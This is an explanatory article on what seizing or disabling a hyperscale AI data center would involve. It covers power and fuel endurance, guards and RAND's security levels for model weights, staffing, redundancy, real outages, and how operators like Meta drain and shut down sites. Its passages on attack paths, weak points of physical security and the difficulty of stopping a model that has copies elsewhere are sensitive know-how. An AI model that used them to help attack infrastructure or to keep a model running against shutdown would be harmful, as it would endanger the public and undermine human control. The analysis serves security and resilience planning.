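# What physically seizing or disabling a hyperscale data center would involve

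## What a hyperscale data center is and who guards and runs it

A hyperscale data center is a very large computing site that draws from tens of megawatts of electricity to more than a gigawatt, usually to serve one cloud or AI company. Its servers store files, run websites, process payments and government records and, increasingly, train and run AI models. Because so much work depends on comparatively few buildings, people with very different aims have tried to shut one down or take one over. Police have carried servers out of data centers, soldiers have occupied them, drones have struck them, and operators have switched off their own. Their success depended on the site's machinery and on the people who knew how to run it.

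The word hyperscale refers to ownership as much as to size. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* uses it for sites that cloud and AI companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build. Hyperscale sites are usually contrasted with colocation sites, where the building's owner rents space to many customers, each with its own servers.

### Parts and scale

Engineers measure a data center's size by its rated IT load, the maximum power, in megawatts, that it can supply to its computing equipment. Chmura, an American economic consultancy, puts a typical hyperscale data center at 40 to 100 megawatts or more, with 300,000 to 500,000 square feet of floor space, or roughly five to nine American football fields. Sites of that size are recent. The average new data center had 15 megawatts of capacity between 2010 and 2015 and more than 65 by 2025, according to the Gardner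 Institute (2026), a policy research center at the University of Utah.

AI sites now far exceed this. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements, covers 99 of them with a combined rated IT load of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The data center figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of them because equipment stands idle or needs maintenance. The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts. These rankings go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second as of November 6, at 946 megawatts, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company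 Anthropic. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Computing capacity is a second measure of a data center's size. Because sites use different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match a site's theoretical peak speed. Colossus 2 has about 1.475 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months in computing capacity but every ten months in power, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

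The chips sit in data halls, long rooms of cabinets called racks. A rack in an ordinary data center might draw around 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's standard AI rack holds 72 processors in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts rated IT load at about 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone, so a site with a rated IT load of 1,000 megawatts has about 877 megawatts of AI servers. At 100 kilowatts per rack, that is about 8,800 racks and 630,000 processors. The true numbers are somewhat lower because real racks draw more than 100 kilowatts.

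Most data centers are still very different from this. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey of the industry, found that three quarters of operators had no rack at 30 kilowatts or above, and that the most common density was still 4 to 5 kilowatts per rack.

A substation steps down the voltage from the grid and supplies power to the halls. Some AI campuses also burn natural gas in their own turbines, often because the turbines can start before the grid connection is ready. If the main supply fails, batteries (the uninterruptible power supply) carry the site for minutes, and generators, usually diesel, provide longer backup. The plans for one AI campus include 238 generators. How long the backup lasts depends on fuel, maintenance and chance.

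Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, and air alone cannot remove it from a rack that draws 100 kilowatts. Operators of AI halls therefore run liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a loop of water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers or large air-cooled chillers. Engineers measure the extra power this takes with power usage effectiveness, the power of the whole facility divided by the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak value of 1.2 for hyperscale companies, so a site with 1,000 megawatts of computing needs about 1,200 megawatts in all.

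Inside the data center, network switches and cables connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. Fiber lines connect the site to the internet and to the company's other data centers. Distance adds little to response time. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a language model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. An AI company can therefore serve the same customers from a site on another continent if it has spare chips and a copy of the model there.

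Technicians in a control room monitor temperatures, electrical loads and alarms, while guards watch cameras and doors, often from a separate room. Most large operators also display some of this information in operations centers elsewhere.

In Epoch AI's model, a hyperscale data center has a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of rated IT load, of which $26 billion is for the servers and networking in the halls and $12 billion is for the land, the buildings and their plant. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. One campus in Texas covers 875 acres, and a fence around a square plot of that size would be seven and a half kilometers long.

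### Guards, gates and RAND's security levels

Cloud companies publicly describe similar layers of physical security. A fence, lights and cameras mark the boundary, and guards at a gate check vehicles and visitors against a list. At the building door, people show a badge and often scan a fingerprint or an eye. An office badge does not open the data halls, which only people with a current reason to be there may enter. Some operators also screen staff on the way out to prevent them from removing storage drives.

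Secrecy does little to protect a hyperscale data center. Its cooling equipment, generators and substation are visible from above, and Epoch AI's analysts use these features to tell AI data centers from warehouses in satellite images. Thousands of construction workers from many firms also know where a large site is.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, gives the fullest public account of how much protection is enough. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model elsewhere without the developer's restrictions. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts possible attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. The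 levels cover software, staff vetting and many other areas, and the table below shows the physical part. Each level also includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Operation that the system should thwart | Physical protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | An ordinary cloud company's data center, with security guards |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards, entry for authorized people only, limits on visitors and a log of their visits |
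| SL3 | Crime syndicate (ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million) or an insider | At least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders (RAND suggests hourly) and routine ones for planted devices (monthly); test break-ins |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Guards and electronic systems on every route, so that neither one person nor two can get in without further approval; a record of every entry on paper and in software; no phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby |
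| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Several armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the system; frequent inspection of all devices (weekly, for example); protection equal to that for the most closely held US secrets |

Renting space from a standard cloud company satisfies the physical requirements of SL1 and SL2. RAND's researchers doubted that such a company's normal service could meet SL4, and they judged SL5 impossible in 2024 without further research and help from national security agencies. Their experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels but hardly at all on the top two. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a first set of detailed requirements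 for SL5, beginning with those that developers must plan years ahead, such as how to construct the facility.

RAND wrote these levels to prevent theft by an attacker who wants to leave with a copy of the weights, preferably unnoticed. It explicitly set aside the question of keeping a model available to its users. Defending against a force that wants to occupy the building or turn it off is a different problem. RAND's list of 38 ways to reach the weights does include two that come close, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND considered an armed break-in much more expensive and riskier for the attacker than ordinary trespass. It thought only states and exceptionally large criminal organizations could carry out a military takeover, but that it would be "not too difficult" for them, since armies train against far harder targets. Its example is Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centers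 across the country on the day of the 2021 coup and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

Guards at a commercial data center therefore protect it against thieves, trespassers and insiders, and can delay and report a larger force. A foreign army is restrained mainly by the enormous cost and retaliation that RAND expected such an attack to bring, but a government acting on its own territory faces neither. RAND cautions that its analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign one working in secret, and that a company will find its model weights significantly harder to secure than the report implies if its own country's intelligence services use the power of the state against targets at home.

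Someone who seizes the machines may also be unable to read the data on them. RAND warned that encryption alone does not defeat an intruder with physical access, who can plant something and wait until an authorized user logs in. This works only if nobody notices the intrusion. After an open seizure, authorized users have no reason to log in again unless somebody forces them, so encryption of stored data probably protects better against a militia than against a spy. Machines that are running when seized are harder to protect, because a model in use normally sits in memory in readable form. Partly for this reason, RAND recommended confidential computing at SL4, a technique (still immature in 2024) that decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. At SL5 it added a requirement that there be no other way to get the keys. If the owner loses or destroys the key, nobody can recover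 the data, including whoever holds the building.

### The people on site and the people elsewhere

Very few people work in a finished data center, considering its cost. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit body, reports that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. The figure comes from the data center companies. A George Mason University policy brief (2026) repeats it and calls such sites "deliberately low-labor".

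Other figures vary by source. Pitcock (2026) wrote in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that AI sites typically have more than a thousand workers each as operations begin and grow. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which runs such sites and has an interest in a high number. Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group with an interest in a low one, estimated that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data center jobs in the United States in 2024.

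The two are closer when measured per megawatt. Food & Water Watch took Virginia's capacity of 5,050 megawatts as a third of the national total, so its national estimate implies about 1.5 permanent workers per megawatt. The 5,400 jobs in announcements that the state's development agency collected imply about 1.1. If Pitcock had sites of around a gigawatt in mind, a thousand workers would also be about one per megawatt, though that count may include people who are still fitting out later buildings. Hyperscale companies can manage with fewer. Google expects 200 permanent jobs at a 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City, or 0.4 per megawatt, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. Colocation companies need more workers because each customer wants service. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that they employ more than ten times as many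 people per square foot as hyperscale companies.

A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks. A staff of 50 could therefore keep at most about a dozen people on site around the clock, even if all of them worked in rotation. In practice many, including managers, planners and the people who install new equipment, work ordinary days, so fewer are there at night.

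Operators normally keep guards and facilities technicians on site day and night, and at large sites some server technicians too. Facilities technicians inspect, test and repair the chillers, pumps, switchgear, generators and batteries, as described in ITPro's *Data center staff are getting burnt out*. Server technicians replace failed processors, drives and cables. Neither job requires knowing what the servers are computing, and the technicians mostly do not know.

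Operators manage almost all of the computing over the network. Engineers in other cities, often in other countries, install software, assign work to servers, restart them, and grant or cancel the accounts that let others do the same. A technician on site can pull out a server but may have no account on it. Operators publish much less about how they control the building's power and cooling equipment. Remote staff can usually see temperatures and alarms, but some companies let only people on site open a circuit breaker or start a chiller.

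Under RAND's security levels, the group with real authority over a model can be small. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code against the weights, through a channel that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies, each of which needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. At an ordinary site, few or none of these people are in the building. At SL5, outside connections to the isolated network are allowed only for essential production work, and everyone else must come in person, so someone who took over such a site might find people with this authority inside. SL5 also adds bodyguards and other protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material, to make threats and extortion less likely to succeed.

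Whoever takes the building therefore needs both groups. Without facilities technicians, the plant will run on its automatic controls until a pump trips or a generator needs fuel. Chips that lose their cooling slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage, which takes minutes at most in racks of 100 kilowatts. The engineers elsewhere can cancel accounts, withdraw encryption keys and send the work to another site, so without them the building may be of little use to its new holder. Replacements are hard to find even in peacetime. More than half of the operators whom Donnellan and colleagues surveyed in 2026 had trouble finding qualified candidates for open jobs, and electrical skills were a particular gap. The new holder would also depend on suppliers for spare parts and fuel, and on a grid company willing to keep the power on.

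The operator may not be the only company involved. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI's researchers often cannot tell who uses a given site, or how much of it. The campus in Abilene, Texas, involves at least three companies. Crusoe is developing it, Oracle provides the computing and OpenAI uses it. An official with a court order for "the data center" would have to know which company controls what the order is meant to stop.

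### Seizing, disabling, stopping and destroying

Seizing a data center means taking physical control of the site or its equipment, whether or not it keeps running. Disabling it means stopping it from computing, whether or not anyone takes control of it. Police who remove a single rack have seized equipment but disabled almost nothing, while a company that switches off its own building has disabled it without anyone seizing it. Soldiers at the gate may have seized a site that keeps working normally under remote control, at least until someone decides to stop it.

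Stopping one AI system can be a much smaller task than disabling a site, because a large data center may run many jobs for many customers, and its engineers can end one without stopping the others. But the task can also extend well beyond the site. A popular model usually runs in several places at once, and even RAND's SL3, which restricts copies, allows separate ones for training, research and public use. RAND put the largest models of 2024 in the terabytes, small enough to fit on a few ordinary drives. Closing one building may therefore interrupt a training run or slow a service down, but the model will survive wherever another copy exists. Stopping it permanently would require reaching every copy or everyone able to start one.

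Destroying a site means damaging it so badly that it cannot return to work without rebuilding. The difference from disabling is one of degree, and the practical test is how long recovery takes. A site that has lost only its power can restart once the power returns, with some checking and some failed parts, while one that has lost its halls needs new buildings and chips. The fastest companies have gone from empty land to an operating AI data center in under two years. By Epoch AI's cost model, the equipment for one gigawatt would cost $26 billion, assuming manufacturers could supply it. Destroying a site also gives up any control that seizing it might have brought, since nothing is left to run.

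Operator shutdowns, police raids, armed occupations and missile strikes seem to have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

- Who acted, and by what authority? An operator needs nobody's permission to switch off its own machines, while police need a warrant or a statute. Armies in wartime answer to the law of war, under which they may attack only a military objective. A saboteur has no authority at all.
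- What stopped, and how soon? The answer may be one server, one customer, one building or a whole region, the name that cloud companies give to a service area with several groups of data centers. The delay may be seconds or weeks, and it matters whether the interruption came from the action itself or from something that it set off, such as a fire or a precautionary shutdown.
- What did the actor control afterwards? Having the keys to a building, having working servers and having readable data are different degrees of control, and an actor may well hold the first without the other two.
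- What survived elsewhere, and how long did recovery take? Copies of data, spare capacity in other buildings and staff who can work from another city all shorten an outage. Recovery also has stages: a provider may restore most services within hours and spend months replacing equipment, or find that some customers kept no second copy and have lost their data.

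## Backup power and network links when they are tested

Operators expect occasional grid failures, so they build data centers that normally keep running without outside power. How long a site can do this depends on its spare equipment and fuel. In July 2024, dozens of data centers in Northern Virginia left the grid within seconds and ran on their own power. In September 2025, a fire in one building in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped hundreds of government systems, many of them for weeks.

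### Batteries, then generators

When the voltage from the grid drops, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's 2025 *Incident Review* describes three designs. Some operators install batteries in large units of 2 to 5 megawatts, each serving many racks. Others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in every rack. The third design uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. If the grid does not recover, the generators start and transfer switches connect the building to them.

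Large sites need dozens of generators. JLARC found a median of 35 per data center site in Virginia. According to the Breathe Project, an environmental group, the state had permitted more than 10,500 generators for data centers by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts. That averages about 2.6 megawatts each.

The changeover to backup power sometimes fails. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the answers of 129 people whose organizations had suffered significant power-related outages. Asked for up to three common causes, 39 percent named the UPS, 34 percent the transfer switch and 28 percent the generators. The shortage of electrical equipment may be adding to the problem, since some owners have bought secondhand units or turned to suppliers with no track record in data centers. But outages are getting rarer, and fewer than half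 of the operators in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had one in the past three years.

### Spare units and the Uptime Institute's tiers

N is the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. A site that draws 120 megawatts and has 3-megawatt generators needs 40 of them, so N is 40. With N+1 redundancy it has 41, so one can break down or be out for repair without affecting the servers. With 2N it has 80, in two sets that can each carry the whole site. N+1 is much cheaper, but if all 41 generators feed the building through one switchboard, they can't power it when that switchboard fails. Designers therefore duplicate the route as well as the generators. Power Magazine recommends that critical servers have two power inputs, so that each input can draw from a different route.

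The Uptime Institute, a company that advises and certifies data centers, grades these arrangements in four tiers. The table combines the descriptions in the institute's *Tier Certification* with unit counts for each tier from Siemens, an electrical equipment maker.

| Tier | Power and cooling units | Routes to the servers | What can still interrupt computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, basic capacity | N | One | Maintenance, or a failure of any unit or route |
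| II, redundant components | N+1 | One | Maintenance, a failure of the route, and sometimes a failure of a unit |
| III, concurrently maintainable | N+1 | Two | An equipment failure or an operator's mistake, but no planned maintenance |
| IV, fault tolerant | N still available after any one failure | Two, both in use | More than one failure at a time |

A 2N design, which has two complete sets of equipment, is a common way to reach Tier IV because if one set is lost, the other remains. Tier IV also requires physical barriers between the duplicate systems, known as compartmentalization. Most data centers are built to Tier III, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*, partly so that technicians don't have to do dangerous work on live equipment.

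According to Cummins, an American engine maker, the Uptime Institute treats the generators at Tier III and IV sites as the primary source of power and the grid as a cheaper alternative. The generators must therefore have no limit on consecutive running hours at N load, a rule that Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes.

A tier describes a site's equipment and does not predict how often the site will fail. Uptime Institute (2021) says it stopped attaching expected hours of downtime to the tiers in 2009 because how people run a site matters so much. It also finds that builders execute more than 85 percent of designs incorrectly, though it sells the inspections that would catch such errors. In November 2025, a mistake during cooling system maintenance at a CyrusOne data center stopped trading systems at CME, the American futures exchange, for about 11 hours.

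Some AI sites have much less redundancy. Donnellan and colleagues write that companies built some large training sites quickly, on designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, though newer ones tend toward Tier III. Operators have more reason to save money on redundancy at training sites, where an interruption loses work and leaves chips idle, than at sites that answer users' requests, where it cuts users off. A site without generators stops computing soon after its batteries run down.

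### How long the fuel lasts

A site with a rated IT load of 100 megawatts and 20 percent overhead for cooling and other equipment draws 120 megawatts. At 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, its generators burn 32,400 liters an hour, or about 780,000 liters a day.

Manufacturers' figures support that rate. Caterpillar's *C175-16 Diesel Generator Sets* lists 810.7 liters an hour at 3,000 kilowatts, or 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2023) lists 796 liters an hour, or 0.265, for a generator of the same size. The rule of thumb in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The nine major steps of designing generator fuel systems*, 7 US gallons an hour for every 100 kilowatts, also gives 0.265. A Cummins model with a data center rating uses slightly less, about 0.25, which would reduce the example's consumption to 30,000 liters an hour. Generators are less efficient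 when lightly loaded. The 3,000-kilowatt Cummins burns about 0.275 liters per kilowatt-hour at half load and 0.31 at a quarter, so a 2N site that shares its load among all 80 machines burns slightly more than one that runs only 40.

Operators differ widely in how much fuel they store. The Uptime Institute's tier standards require at least 12 hours of fuel (Uptime Institute, 2026). Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives up to 48 hours for Microsoft's own sites, and Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. For the example site, 12 hours of fuel is about 390,000 liters, 48 hours is about 1.56 million, and 96 hours is about 3.1 million.

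These figures assume full load, and the fuel could last for less or more time in practice. Pumps cannot draw out everything in a tank, and engineers may count on as little as 80 percent of it. If the 1.56 million liters is the tanks' total capacity rather than the usable fuel, 48 hours would shrink to about 38. But few sites run at full capacity, and an operator in trouble can switch off less important work. At 70 percent of full load, a 48-hour supply would last nearly three days.

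After that the site depends on deliveries. A large road tanker holds about 35,000 liters, so the example site would need 22 tankers a day. Donnellan and colleagues point out that a grid failure can itself disrupt diesel supplies, and neighboring data centers would be ordering from the same depots. Only 65 percent of the operators they asked include fuel in their risk assessments. A site with a rated IT load of a gigawatt would need 7.8 million liters a day, or a tanker every six or seven minutes, which is hard to imagine anyone sustaining. An AI campus with its own gas turbines needs a working pipeline instead of tankers. Without a grid connection, an operator or occupying force can therefore expect to run a diesel-backed site for between half a day and four days, unless fuel arrives or much of the computing stops.

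### Separate fiber routes

Operators protect their network links in much the same way. A well-connected data center has at least two fiber cables that leave the building at different points, follow different roads and end at different exchanges. If one breaks, routers send its traffic over the others, provided they have enough spare capacity. Using two telecommunications companies does not guarantee separate routes, because both may lease fiber in the same duct.

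If a data center loses every network cable but still has power, its servers keep running, and a training job that needs nothing from outside may continue. But customers and the remote engineers who manage its computing cannot connect to it.

Donnellan and colleagues collected 122 publicly reported outages for 2025. The leading cause was damage to cables outside the data center, at more than double its average rate for 2020 to 2025. The collection comes largely from news reports and so favors large, visible failures, but cable damage does tend to take longer to repair because crews have to find the break and reach it. In July 2025, a fire at Cairo's Ramses telephone exchange disrupted connections across Egypt, including emergency and financial services. Separate cables would not have helped anyone whose cables all met in that building. They also don't help when an engineer sends a wrong setting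 to every router. Configuration errors were the most common cause of network outages in the same analysis, named by 41 percent of respondents, compared with 25 percent for broken lines.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and short-circuited it. Many faults on power lines clear by themselves, so automatic controls switch a line off and then try switching it back on. This fault was permanent, and the controls at each end of the line tried three times, at staggered moments. As a result, the area went through six voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to NERC. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

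Battery systems normally cover such a dip and return the servers to the grid a moment later. But many data centers also have a control that counts the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centers. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centers dropped off, and that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. Most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours, and its return caused no significant trouble.

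The grid now had more generation than demand. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage climbed to 7 percent above normal until operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. NERC judged neither change dangerous that evening but warned that larger events could be.

The backup power inside the buildings worked as designed. The test was mild, since the grid recovered within two minutes and the sites needed only hours of fuel. NERC was also focused on the grid, so its account would probably not have mentioned a few failed servers. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that a switch to batteries looks like a clean success in the electrical room, while the power plants have to absorb the consequences.

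The problem has grown with the industry. About 40 data centers dropped a similar 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. On July 22, 2026, a conductor came loose from another 230-kilovolt line in the same part of Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts left the grid, the largest such event that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has experienced. Wharton (2026) explains in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the load left in two waves, because the first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect. According to preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility, the customers were back on the grid within 30 minutes this time. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "disconnecting too early". Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding rules by the end of 2026, but rules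 on how large a dip data centers must tolerate will probably not follow until 2027.

An AI site the size of Colossus 2 could alone draw about as much power as the 70 data centers that disconnected from the grid in 2024. Stopping such a site suddenly would give the grid a shock of about the same size. Reducing its load in steps that the grid operator knows about beforehand would avoid that shock.

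### Daejeon, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for much of the government. At around 8:20 p.m. on Friday, September 26, 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at its Daejeon data center after a lithium-ion UPS battery overheated while workers were removing it. The fire destroyed all 384 batteries and directly damaged 96 of the site's 647 systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. Staff shut down the other 551, which were undamaged, as a precaution.

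Cooling was working again by Sunday morning, but restoring the computer systems took far longer. On Monday, September 29, the government said the 96 damaged systems would need up to a month (Lee 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). That afternoon, 73 services were back (BEST Magazine, *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*). By October 2, 110 of 647 were running, or 17 percent (Asia Business Daily, *We Will Accelerate Recovery*), and by October 7, 163 were, or 25 percent (Asia Business Daily, *NIRS Fire*). The official total of affected systems then rose to 709, and a third of these, 238, were running on October 11 (Asia Business Daily, *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire*). On October 23, nearly four weeks after the fire, 450 were running and more than a third were still down (w.media 2025, *South Korea DC fire*). Police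 had by then booked five people for professional negligence.

Dust covering the fifth-floor computer room caused part of the delay, because crews had to take equipment apart, clean it and test it before they could trust it. But the main reason was probably that the service had few standby servers elsewhere. Standby servers can take over if the main site is lost, but if only the data has been copied to another site, somebody has to rebuild the system around it. None of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers, and only 4.3 percent of the systems at Daejeon did, according to figures from a lawmaker's office in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Data from 352 systems was backed up remotely.

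Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, an internal cloud service, unconnected with Google, where civil servants stored their working documents. It held 858 terabytes, which officials judged virtually unrecoverable.

More batteries or generators would not have helped in Daejeon, where the fire started in the power supply. Redundancy within a building protects it against the loss of a supply or a machine. The barriers required for Tier IV can confine a fire to one set of equipment, but only a second site protects against losing the whole building, and only a second copy protects against losing the data. Cloud companies therefore divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and network connections, and customers can pay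 to run in more than one. Even this has limits, since drone strikes in the Gulf in 2026 disabled zones of Amazon's cloud.

An AI company can easily back up its model weights, since even those of a very large model would fill only a small fraction of G-Drive. Providing spare chips is harder, because a standby for one of the largest sites would cost about as much as the site itself.

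## Operators shutting down their own computing

An operator that decides to stop its own computing can choose when to do it, unlike in the unplanned interruptions in Virginia and Daejeon. It also already employs the technicians on site and the engineers elsewhere, so it can carry out an orderly shutdown, a planned sequence that stops a site without losing work or breaking equipment. Facebook, now Meta, rehearsed parts of that sequence every week. Twitter skipped much of it when it left its Sacramento data center in December 2022. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced research computing for days at a time without closing a building.

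### The steps in order

Before shutting down any machines, the operator has to decide what to stop and for how long. It needs to know which customers and which of its own services depend on the site, and whether its other data centers have the capacity to take over the work. If it doesn't check, it will discover those dependencies only when services fail.

Engineers then drain the site, which means moving its traffic and work to other data centers. Users may notice slower responses but no outage. If engineers skip this step, every request in progress fails, and the other data centers receive the site's whole load at once, which can overload them.

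After redirecting traffic to other sites, engineers still need to copy any file or database whose only current copy is at the site before the shutdown. A training run can move only if an equally large group of chips is free somewhere else. Before stopping the run, engineers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other numbers the training software needs to continue. If the run stops without warning, it restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. A run on 100,000 chips that saves once an hour would lose half an hour on average, or 50,000 chip-hours.

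Once the work is saved, engineers cancel the jobs before switching off the machines, because the software that manages a large group of servers treats a vanished job as a failure and normally restarts it on another machine. Databases also need a moment to write data from memory to their drives.

Operators shut down the servers next, usually starting with the computing machines, then storage, and finally the network, because engineers elsewhere need it to reach everything else. Shutting a server down through its operating system closes its files properly, while a loss of power may leave them half-written. Databases can usually repair themselves from a log, but checking thousands of them takes time.

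Operators keep the cooling on until the equipment has cooled down, because chips that overheat switch themselves off and lose any unsaved work. Electricians disconnect the power last, after disabling the generators' automatic start. Otherwise, the generators would start as they do when the grid fails.

A very large site should disconnect and reconnect its load in steps. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems in AI data centers, explains that rapid reconnection can lower the grid's frequency and the local voltage. The sudden disconnections in Virginia raised both.

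Operators rarely go through the whole shutdown sequence. Most stop after moving workloads off the site, because an idle site that still has power is much easier to bring back than one that has been powered down.

### How Facebook drained its data centers

Facebook temporarily lost one or more whole data centers in a handful of incidents each year, usually because of a power or network failure. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes the software of the same name that Facebook's engineers used to move traffic away from a failing site. By 2018 they had used it for more than four years, in more than 100 incidents, including software failures that affected only part of a site.

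Maelstrom works through a runbook, a list of tasks with the order in which they must happen. The tasks differ with the kind of traffic:

- Any web server can answer a request for a page. Engineers lower a setting that fixes the share of requests going to the site, often in several steps, so that the other data centers can adjust to the extra load.
- A messaging app keeps each user connected to a particular server. Engineers first send new connections elsewhere, then close the existing ones so that the users' phones reconnect to another site. In one test the first task took 3 minutes and the second 61.
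- A database that accepts changes has one primary copy and several secondary ones. Engineers promote a secondary copy in another data center to primary and direct the changes there.
- Storage systems constantly copy data between sites. Engineers point readers to copies elsewhere and stop sending new data to the site they are emptying.

The order matters because services depend on each other. A web server fetches data from many other services, so engineers have to redirect users' requests away from the site before they drain those services, and restore the services before they bring the requests back. In one test, engineers restored web traffic while a service it depended on was still drained. Errors continued for more than five hours, until somebody restored that service too. The engineers then added the dependency to the runbook.

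Maelstrom checks the health of each service before and after a task. If a check fails, Maelstrom stops and waits for a person. In a real emergency the person may override the check, and engineers review every override afterwards. The team first hoped to automate the process fully, but found human judgment too difficult to write into software.

Practice made the largest difference at Facebook. The first drills covered only the web servers, took more than 10 hours and often broke something. By 2018 the company was running several drills a week on live traffic, at different times of day, and the software drained hundreds of services. Four times a year it also ran a harsher storm test, in which engineers stopped all traffic between a data center's services and the rest of the company, stopped copying data, and cut the data center off from the network.

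Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that Facebook drained all traffic from a data center during a real disaster. Web traffic was gone after 10 minutes, all user-facing traffic after 40, and the rest, including traffic from internal systems, after 110. Draining the same services one after another would have taken about eleven and a half hours, but Facebook's Maelstrom system drained independent services at the same time. The runbook for draining one site's user traffic had 79 tasks, but the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the minimum time, had only eight.

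Restoring the site took longer, at 50 minutes for web traffic and two hours for everything. Many data centers share the load of a drained site, but the returning load falls on a single site whose caches (stores of recently used data) are empty, so engineers bring users back slowly. In an earlier recovery, a storage system copied the data it had missed at more than ten times its normal rate, which filled the network between data centers and delayed other services that users needed.

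Facebook could do all this only because its other sites had spare capacity. Without it, the extra traffic could have overloaded them one after another. AI services are more constrained, since few companies leave many of their expensive chips idle.

With an hour's warning that someone planned to stop the service by taking over a data center, Facebook's engineers could have moved all of the building's users elsewhere. The new holder would have gained a powered, working site that served nobody. The stored data would still have been on the drives, though, because draining a site moves only its traffic.

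### From draining a site to switching it off

Meta's drills have gone further since then. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) traces the company's disaster program to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In 2016 Jay Parikh, then a senior Facebook engineering executive, told audiences that recovery was the difficult part, comparing a drained site to a childhood toy that was easier to take apart than to put back together (AIwire, 2016).

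A drained data center still has its servers running. In a 2023 article for @Scale, a conference series for engineers who run very large systems, Meta described a drill that turns the servers off as well. Meta wanted to prepare for a demand curtailment, a requirement to use less electricity. That would have meant shutting down a large region completely while it was serving users and live video and undergoing maintenance, which nobody at Meta had tried. The exercises, called Power Storms, test a graceful shutdown and the recovery from it. Meta limited the recovery time because a region that took too long to return would be no different from one lost for good, and might need a complete rebuild.

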